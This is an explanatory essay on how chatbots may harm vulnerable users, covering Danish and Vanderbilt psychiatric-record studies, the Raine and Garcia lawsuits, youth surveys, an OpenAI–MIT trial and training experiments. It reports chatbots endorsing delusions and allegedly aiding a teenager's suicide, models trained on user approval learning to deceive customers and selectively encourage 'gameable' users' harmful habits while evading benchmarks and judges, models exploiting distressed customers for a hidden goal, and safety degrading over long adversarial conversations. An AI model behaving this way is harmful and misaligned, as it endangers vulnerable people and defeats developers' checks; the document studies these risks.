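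Hospital records cover a known number of patients. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 people whom the region's psychiatric services had treated between September 2022 and June 2025. According to PsyPost, they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found that 181 notes mentioned chatbots, and judged that 38 patients, about 1 in 1,400, had suffered potentially harmful consequences. These included delusions and other psychiatric problems. The notes also recorded helpful uses, such as learning about symptoms or easing loneliness.

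These 38 are probably a fraction of the real cases, because a case was recorded only if staff asked about chatbots or the patient mentioned them, and someone wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that these cases were only "the tip of the iceberg". Mentions of harmful use rose during the study, but he attributes part of this to greater awareness among staff. A search of notes also can't show whether a chatbot was responsible for what happened.

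In a larger American study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026 for patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis and whose notes mentioned AI. They found 73 such patients. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups.

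| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The raters also judged what role the chatbot played in the 28 linked cases. In 18 it was an amplifier that worsened distorted ideas the patient already had. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in only three was it a catalyst that set off new symptoms, according to Lee (2026) in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study.

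Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) gives the rate of AI psychosis as 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%. That total includes everyone who received mental health care at the centre, most of whom presumably had no psychosis, so the rate among psychotic patients must be higher. The count also omits patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots.

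Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about strange new experiences. Someone who has lived with schizophrenia for ten years may already have an explanation for the voices and a psychiatrist to discuss them with. But doctors may also question new patients more closely about the preceding weeks, and so record more chatbot use. People in a first episode are also often young, and young adults use chatbots heavily. The comparison with neutral users makes age a less likely explanation, but that group has only 17 people.

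Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy, but the timing is weak evidence. Most of the cases would probably have come late even if GPT-4o had been no worse than its predecessor, because about 23 of the study's 40 months followed the release, ChatGPT's audience grew enormously over the period, and doctors learned to ask about chatbot use.

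### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

A chatbot causes a delusion if the person would otherwise have stayed well. It worsens one if the person would have become ill anyway, but less severely or later. It merely appears in one if the illness would have taken the same course with different content. Chat transcripts and clinical notes can't show which happened in a given case, because nobody can observe the same person without the chatbot.

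AI appears in some delusions without causing them. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later appeared in similar delusions. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use seem to fit this pattern. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can answer someone who thinks it is sending him messages and tell him that he is right.

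The best-supported claim is that chatbots worsen existing delusions. Bergson and colleagues' raters saw this in most of their cases, Mehta and colleagues found the pattern that such worsening would produce, and the transcripts contain thousands of messages in which a chatbot endorsed a delusion. But contradicting a delusion often doesn't help either, so some of these people might have got worse whatever the chatbot wrote.

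The argument that chatbots cause psychosis relies heavily on cases of people with no previous illness. In *“You’re Not Crazy”*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and stimulants can trigger psychosis. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that she had also hardly slept for several nights, and that the chatbot had told her, "You're at the edge of something."

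A patient's lack of psychiatric history is weaker evidence than it seems that a chatbot caused their psychosis, because everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode. Among a billion users, many will have a first episode in any year, and many of those will have used a chatbot the week before.

Brooks's case is different because delusions persist despite contrary evidence, and he gave up his belief after people ignored him and another chatbot contradicted him. He may never have been psychotic, and may just have trusted a source that gave him false evidence for 300 hours, like the rational user in Chandra and colleagues' model. If so, ChatGPT could have caused his false belief even if chatbots never cause psychosis. People use "AI psychosis" for both kinds of case, so those who argue over whether AI can cause it may have different kinds in mind.

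### A very small group, or one person in ten

Altman has written that serious problems can arise for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, and the newspaper cited estimates that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Among a billion users, that would be 50 million to 150 million people, while OpenAI's weekly estimate for possible psychosis or mania would be 700,000.

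These figures describe different things and could all be right. Many healthy people hold odd ideas, such as the belief that strangers are sending them hidden signals. Mehta and colleagues explain that clinicians worry when someone is convinced of such an idea, preoccupied with it and distressed by it. Hours of daily validation might increase all three. If chatbots pushed one in a thousand prone people into a serious delusion each year, that would be 50,000 to 150,000 people, still a very small percentage of users. Nobody has measured the real proportion. A company that protects only users with a known illness would have missed Brooks and, if the higher estimates are right, would miss most of the people at risk.

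### What could settle it

A study planned at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford would match patients' chat transcripts with their medical records, since researchers can't ethically try to make volunteers delusional. This could establish the order of events, such as whether a patient stopped sleeping before or after the chatbot began to endorse the delusion. If the illness usually came first, chatbots would seem more likely to amplify it than to cause it. To estimate how much chatbots add to the risk, the researchers would also need transcripts from similar people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well.

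Only random assignment could rule out the possibility that people who are already becoming ill seek out long conversations. An AI company could run an A/B test comparing new diagnoses among users randomly assigned to a more or a less sycophantic model. Suppose that 25 in 100,000 users have a first psychotic episode each year and that the more sycophantic model raises this rate by a tenth. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting the difference would take about 6.4 million users in each group for a year, which is more patients than any hospital has. A company has enough users, but to learn their diagnoses it would need their consent to link its data to health records. It would also need a good reason to keep giving half of them the model it suspected was worse.

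A smaller trial could avoid that last problem by offering protection instead of withholding it. Researchers could recruit people in early psychosis who already use chatbots and intend to continue, and give a random half of them a version that doesn't endorse delusions. If that half recovered faster or relapsed less often, that would be good evidence that ordinary chatbots make the illness worse. The trial couldn't show whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, because everyone in it would already be ill.

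## People in crisis and minors: court records and surveys

Doctors' notes seldom record what a chatbot wrote, and companies' statistics don't show what happened to a user afterwards. A lawsuit over a death can reveal both. The family may have a phone with months of conversations on it, and the company has its own copy and its internal documents. During the stage called discovery, each side can use the court's powers to obtain what the other holds.

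Most of what the public has seen so far comes from early court filings. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs describe what they believe happened and choose excerpts that support them. The defendant then chooses other excerpts for its reply. The law firm Tyson & Mendes quotes an allegation from one complaint that OpenAI knew that "capturing users' emotional reliance meant market dominance". This is the plaintiffs' account of what the company understood, not a line from an internal memo, and they would need emails, minutes or testimony to prove it.

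Lawyers also choose which cases to bring. Edelson PC (2026), the firm behind several of the best-known suits, charges clients nothing unless it wins, so it has a reason to prefer families with the most damaging transcripts.

In April 2026, the law firm Edelson sued OpenAI on behalf of families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the shooter's account eight months before the shooting, and that managers overruled staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, which establishes that fact without a trial, but the alleged dispute among its staff remains unproven.

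### Adam Raine's seven months with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the case, Raine v. OpenAI, the first of its kind against the company.

Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for everyday tasks such as homework and preparing for his driving test. He gradually confided in it about his mental health, and in December he allegedly told it that he was thinking about suicide. His parents allege that over the following months ChatGPT discussed methods with him, helped him write a note, and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt.

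The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o's sycophancy and humanlike manner. But Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update that it later withdrew, and most of the alleged events also came before GG, the earlier version that OpenAI restored in its place. If the allegations are right, the dangerous behaviour wasn't confined to the one release that OpenAI has admitted was a mistake.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger. Arshad reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. According to Tyson & Mendes, the software classified some of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents argue that OpenAI could have ended these conversations, just as it blocks requests for copyrighted material.

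Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, which may well be a false alarm. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, someone in no danger would have to send about 37,700 messages, or roughly 180 a day for seven months, to collect 377 flags. A teenager writing a novel about suicide could collect them faster, so a person would still have to read some of the conversation. Since OpenAI's investigations team reportedly wasn't yet looking for signs of self-harm, the software could have flagged Adam's messages hundreds of times without anyone on that team noticing.

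ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide are harder to interpret, because the count would include replies that named a suicide helpline or urged Adam to stay safe, as well as any that encouraged him. ChatGPT also mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, which could partly reflect the length of its answers.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as calling the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, from several years before he first used it.

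The first argument and much of what the parents allege can both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous help in the next. Arshad reports that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and Moore and colleagues found the same mixture in their transcripts.

The second argument bears on whether Adam might have died anyway. It makes it less plausible that ChatGPT created his suicidal thoughts, but his parents could still be right that ChatGPT made him more likely to act on them. The argument could also count against OpenAI, because if Adam described years of suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, his messages to it contained unusually clear evidence that he was vulnerable.

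Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published excerpts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. In December it added that the family wanted only some of them to remain sealed. Currier (2025) quotes a Washington Post article from the same month that charted Adam's growing involvement with ChatGPT more systematically, but the article relied on an analysis of his account provided by the family's lawyers.

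### Where the case stands

The case is still pending, and no court has decided which account of Adam's death is right. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from several California counties, so that one judge could handle their shared questions before trial. He paused them until that judge was appointed, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists a case brought by Brooks, the recruiter who spent 300 hours with ChatGPT and survived, although MLex described all twelve as wrongful death suits.

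The plaintiffs are not mainly minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives details of eight cases, five of them over deaths. Two of the dead were 16 and 17, and the others were 23, 26 and 48.

In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), Bernard and Hendrix describe thirteen more lawsuits filed over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, including for children. Four others came from individuals, whose lawyers expect the cases to join the coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced that one concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

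The Raines are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so it depends partly on what OpenAI could have foreseen, while strict liability depends on whether the product was defective. If the case reaches trial, a jury may therefore have to consider whether OpenAI could have found the problem before it had hundreds of millions of users. In their complaint, the Raines call the death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of OpenAI's design choices.

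### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia had sued over a chatbot before the Raines did. She sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had used Character.AI, a service where people talk to characters with customised personalities, many taken from fiction or modelled on celebrities.

Adam first used a general assistant for homework and later confided in it. On Character.AI, a continuing relationship with a character is a large part of the appeal from the start. Garcia alleges that a character told her son to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, and never directed him to a helpline. Most users would read "come home" as an ordinary line in a romantic story, but a suicidal child could take it as an invitation to die. A tester who judged replies by whether they suited the story would have had no reason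 to object.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to George Mason University (2026), the company compared it to earlier failed lawsuits over music, films, television and video games, and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred this one too. It also argued that product liability law didn't apply because its chatbot was a service.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Some reports overstated this as a ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect what chatbots write. She also treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design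 features. OpenAI now calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. The judge therefore did not decide whether the character's messages contributed to Sewell's death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence. A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial, but researchers may never see the internal documents that a trial would have made public.

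### How many young people use chatbots

The teenagers in these cases belong to a very large group of users. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* mentions OpenAI's first report on teenage use, which the company released in October 2026, nearly four years after launching ChatGPT. A company's figures can include only the users it recognises as teenagers, so independent surveys are a useful check.

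Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of technology, found in 2026 that nearly two in three teenagers and preteens used AI chatbots, according to OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon. Among children aged 9 to 12, nearly half had used a chatbot or AI companion. Some may have tried one only once, with a parent, but there are still too many of these children for developers to treat them as rare users.

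Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. As 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. These figures include adults aged 18 to 22 as well as minors.

Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. They may have turned to it because they were lonely, or become lonelier because they spent less time with people, and a single survey can't show which. But few of them can be completely isolated, because about 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the companion users.

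Many young people probably benefit from chatbots. A teenager who is embarrassed to ask an adult about a health worry can get a clear answer in private, and some of the Danish psychiatric patients benefited too. Adam's parents had no reason to be alarmed by a program that helped with schoolwork. Of Gallup's respondents, 68% had asked for advice, and much of it must have been about exams, friends and what to wear.

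Surveys of this size are poor at finding severe cases. Suppose a chatbot has encouraged 1 in 20,000 young people to harm themselves. A population of 10 million young people would include 500 such cases, but a random sample of 16,000 would contain none of them about 45% of the time. Some of those affected who were sampled might not want to tell an interviewer, and a survey can't include anyone who has died.

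### Why tests miss minors

A chatbot usually has to infer a user's age from what they write. A developer can easily test how a model replies to someone who begins with "I'm 14", but many 14-year-olds never mention their age, and some have a reason to lie about it. ChatGPT's app has carried age ratings of 12+ and 13+, according to Bernard and Hendrix, so a ten-year-old may use a parent's account or enter a false birth date. In an A/B test, that child's ratings of the chatbot's replies would count as an adult's, so even a company that compared its users by age would miss the effect on such children. OpenAI has since introduced software that estimates users' ages.

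Age also changes what counts as a good answer. If a 30-year-old asks for help keeping a health problem from their parents, a model may reasonably respect their privacy. A tester who assumes the user is an adult would approve that reply, but giving it to a 16-year-old who has just attempted suicide could remove the best chance of rescue.

A user's first conversations show little sign of a later crisis. In September 2024, Adam would have looked like any student who needed help with homework. A two-week A/B test that included his account that autumn might have recorded only that he found the product useful and kept using it. He allegedly first mentioned suicide three months later, and he died four months after that. To reproduce this, a tester would need months of conversation, much of it still about school. OpenAI has promised to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations, where the safeguards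 can weaken.

A simpler test, in which a user says outright that they are suicidal, could easily have given a reassuring result. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, a tester who saw one of those replies would have recorded a pass.

OpenAI could not rely on parents to complain, either. Matthew Raine (2025) testified to the US Senate that he and his wife had no idea Adam was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week after he died, they expected to find bullying in his texts or trouble on social media. In written answers to senators, Raine (2025) added that they had thought ChatGPT was "simply a homework helper", and that it had no parental controls when Adam began using it.

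### From cases to a rate

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of people harmed. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered, and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Publicity makes each step more likely, so some of the increase in lawsuits since August 2025 would have occurred even if chatbots had become safer. Many other families may never look at the chats, and so never sue.

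Even a complete list of deaths that followed long conversations with a chatbot wouldn't show how many the chatbot caused. Suppose 10 million teenagers use chatbots and, without chatbots, 5 in 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 500 in total. With chatbots available, many of those 500 would probably have mentioned their distress to one, and their families would find the messages.

Suppose that chatbots contribute to 30 deaths that wouldn't otherwise have happened and prevent 50 others, so the total falls from 500 to 480. Courts might hear about the 30 but not the 50, because nobody sues over a death that didn't happen. Chatbots save lives overall in this case, but the 30 families still have a justified complaint, because a better chatbot might have helped the 50 without harming the 30. If chatbots instead prevented only 10 deaths, the total would rise to 520, and the court records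 could look the same.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare teenagers who use chatbots with equally distressed teenagers who don't. Neither the lawsuits nor Gallup's survey provides such a comparison.

Courts could supply some of the missing evidence. Edelson reports that in January 2026 a federal judge, Sidney Stein, ordered OpenAI to give plaintiffs in a copyright dispute a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's researchers found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, a random sample of 20 million would include about 67,000 such conversations, enough for independent experts to estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly. But the experts couldn't link anonymised conversations to medical or death records, so they wouldn't know what happened to the users.

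## Training experiments and trials with volunteers

Court records describe what happened to particular people, but not what they would have done with a different chatbot. Experimenters can change one thing and compare the results. Some have trained models on simulated users' approval to see whether training alone can produce failures that affect only a few people. Others have randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of ChatGPT.

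### Rewarding a model for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulations that training alone can produce such failures. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and put it in four settings. The model acted as a therapist to people with problems such as gambling or drinking, and tried to book flights or restaurant tables with a tool that always returned an error the customer couldn't see. It also advised people considering something harmful for the first time, and answered political questions.

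Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then adjusted the model to write more as it had in the thumbs-up conversations.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded, or asking whether they still wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. In the therapy setting, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The model called her plan "a clever one" and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

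Real users are unlikely to all reward such advice, so the researchers then divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who might give harmful replies good ratings, and users who preferred sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, much as ChatGPT can draw on its memory of earlier conversations. The gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

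The model could learn to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit this even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful. In another, the users' opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out which type of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

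### Why 2% is enough

Suppose that users give these average ratings (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Gameable user | Other user |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the harmful habit | 9 | 2 |
| Advises caution | 5 | 7 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a model that always advises users to be cautious earns an average of 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96. One that encourages everyone earns 2.14. But a model that encourages gameable users and advises the rest to be cautious earns 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04, the highest of the three.

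The gain over constant caution is 0.08 points, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement. If only 0.1% of users were gameable, the gain would shrink to 0.004 points. Training on approval concentrates harm in this way because people who dislike harmful replies rate them badly, so training removes those replies for everyone except the people who like them.

Training on only the highest-rated conversations can make a small group of users more influential. Each round used 160 conversations and kept the ten with the highest ratings. On average, about three of the 160 would involve a gameable user. If those three were among the ten kept, 2% of users would supply 30% of the examples the model learned to imitate.

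The model also has to recognise gameable users. With the ratings above, encouraging one gains 4 points, while encouraging anyone else loses 5. Encouragement therefore raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable is above 5/9, or about 56%. When half of all users are gameable, a weak clue is enough. When only 2% are, the clue has to be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among others. Being rare gives some protection to people who reveal little about themselves, but much less to someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

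### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, first mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even without added safety examples, the therapy model trained with 2% of users gameable scored about the same as it had before the harmful training. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem because the test prompts didn't include the user profiles that triggered the behaviour.

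The second remedy was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, that removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of booking. The judge often missed this, although the researchers had told it to count hiding an error as deception. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behavior from borderline ones.

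A judge may be more useful for inspecting a finished model, if the developer runs it on conversations like those used in training. Outsiders usually don't have them, so they are more likely to miss a failure that depends on a particular kind of user.

### From simulated users to real ones

Real people may not behave like the simulated users. A gambler might resent being flattered, or never rate a reply. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and say they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it does. They didn't repeat the experiment with real users because it would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

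In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings for 11 small models. Their training method compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful reply only if it already wrote such replies fairly often. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting, but more when giving advice about first-time risks or discussing politics.

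The difference came partly from the instructions. When the researchers told the advice models that they were therapists, the larger ones no longer did worse. Larger models seem to be better at detecting an explicit reason for caution, but also a user's wish for validation. Safety training mattered too. In the therapy setting, mid-sized chatbots did little or no harm, but two base models of the same size, which had no safety training, became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots.

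These results make the original finding look less inevitable, because prior safety training can protect users under some training methods. But Eshuijs and colleagues made half of their users gameable, so they didn't test whether 2% would still be enough. Each training run used only 600 messages, so 2% would have been 12 messages. They also found that most safety benchmarks, and the models' replies before training, poorly predicted which models would become harmful.

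Evidence from live products supports the more general claim that training chatbots on user approval rewards flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built a model to predict which replies would get a thumbs up, but found it unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model favoured flattery. Meta used it only to help choose training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar problem with "Love" reactions, which would mainly reward a positive tone if developers used them alone. These findings are consistent with what OpenAI found after the failed GPT-4o update, and with the high ratings that users gave to some harmful conversations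 with Claude.

People may also approve of advice that harms them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether 15 models would exploit a customer's vulnerability when a business secretly told them what to promote. One simulated airline customer was choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and said money was extremely tight. Without a hidden goal, the model always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial strain in this way. Among recent models, only OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did not, and it pursued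 the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

The models in that study exploited people because they were instructed to, not because they had been trained on users' approval. The study confirms that one sentence can be enough for a model to single out a vulnerable person. So far, only simulations support the claim that training can create this behaviour to win the approval of 2% of users.

### A month with 981 volunteers

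OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional well-being began with a new voice mode. One of the researchers described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment, a 28-day randomized trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

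The 981 American adults who completed the trial received $100 each and had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 109 people. Each group used either text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and discussed either personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

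On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Among people who used ChatGPT for similar amounts of time, those using voice mode did slightly better than those using text. The difference was about 0.1 points on the five-point scale for emotional dependence, and the benefits of voice faded with heavier use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

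Comparing people with similar use partly undoes the random assignment, because the voice affected how long people used the chatbot. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who chose to type for 15 minutes a day may have differed from someone who talked that long because the voice was lively. With effects this small, the New York Times's summary that voice made no difference is accurate enough.

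Time spent was more clearly associated with the outcomes. When the researchers split participants into ten groups by total use, those in the highest groups socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use.

### What the heaviest users chose

The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot has no effect on their social life. The researchers adjusted for participants' scores at the start, but this can't correct for later events.

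The correlation between total use and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.22, so differences in use accounted for about 5% of the variation. Heavy use might still seriously harm a few people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning daily time limits to people who already talk to a chatbot for hours.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, surveyed people outside the trial and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the advanced voice mode on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from randomly selected users of that mode. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but few people in either group did.

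The survey appeared as an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it missed anyone who used only the phone app. An automated analysis of conversations found larger differences. Among about 6,000 power users, most showed hardly any signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that platform-wide averages could hide effects on such a small group.

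### Seven-tenths of a person

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the trial's participants resembled those users, the expected number of such people among them would be

981 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.7

About half of trials this size would therefore include nobody with these signs in a given week. If different people showed the signs each week, the expected number of people over the four weeks could reach 2.7, but they would be spread across nine groups.

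The true number was probably lower. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and more than 60% didn't complete it. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or took more than 72 hours to complete a weekly survey, as a person in a crisis easily could. They watched for extreme use and saw none. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, about a thirtieth of the daily time Allan Brooks spent on his formula. None of the four main questionnaires measured delusions.

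A larger trial of the same kind would add only a few people of rare types. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India, with 10,101 participants according to Jiang and colleagues. If 0.07% of participants had possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of that size would include about seven of them. To get 100 such people in each of two groups, researchers would need about 286,000 volunteers.

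### Recruiting people at risk

Researchers could instead recruit vulnerable people, but they would have to justify exposing them to possible harm. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. An ethics board approved the MIT trial, which gave participants details of mental health support at the end of each survey. These precautions are sensible for a broadly healthy group, but someone losing touch with reality may be unable to weigh the risks, or may agree to take part because they trust the chatbot.

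Excluding such people also has a downside, because they can still use the product and nobody will have tested it on anyone like them. A company can release a new model to a billion people without asking whether they accept the risk to their mental health, so it would be odd to require it to protect only the people in a careful study of that risk.

One compromise is an enriched sample, in which researchers recruit more people from a high-risk group, as the OpenAI survey did with power users. Suppose a safeguard cuts the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth. If 0.07% of users have these signs, the earlier rule of thumb requires about 570,000 people in each arm. If the signs are ten times as common among very heavy users, a trial of those users needs only about 57,000 per arm. The result might not hold for lighter users, but heavy users may need the safeguard most.

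A company could also randomize the order in which users receive a safeguard. If it plans to prompt everyone to start a new chat after several hours, for example, it could choose at random who gets the prompt this month and who gets it next month. Nobody would wait longer than they might have during an ordinary gradual release. Randomizing is fair only if the company doesn't already know that the safeguard works, and independent monitors should be able to end the trial early. The safeguard could also do harm if, for instance, someone in despair takes the prompt as a rejection.

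A trial of a safeguard for vulnerable users would need a better measure than thumbs-up ratings or daily use, since both could rise as a user got worse. Clinicians could review a sample of conversations from each arm without knowing who had the safeguard, and participants could agree to a follow-up interview. Consent would be more meaningful if people gave it in advance, while they were well, although those most at risk might still decline.

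## Tests with simulated users and long conversations

Researchers can have a language model play a vulnerable user for as many messages as a test requires, which avoids exposing vulnerable volunteers to a chatbot that might harm them.

The need to test long conversations has been clear since February 2023. About a week after Microsoft began letting the public try a chatbot in its Bing search engine, the company reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft then limited each session to five questions, which prevented long conversations but did not make the chatbot better at them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT, whose safeguards worked best in short exchanges. The model might correctly recommend a suicide helpline at first but give a dangerous answer many messages later.

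### Why long conversations go wrong

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this kind of decline in three openly available models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about weapons. A safety classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

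Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st. In every case, most of the fall came within the first six replies, so a fairly short test would have revealed it.

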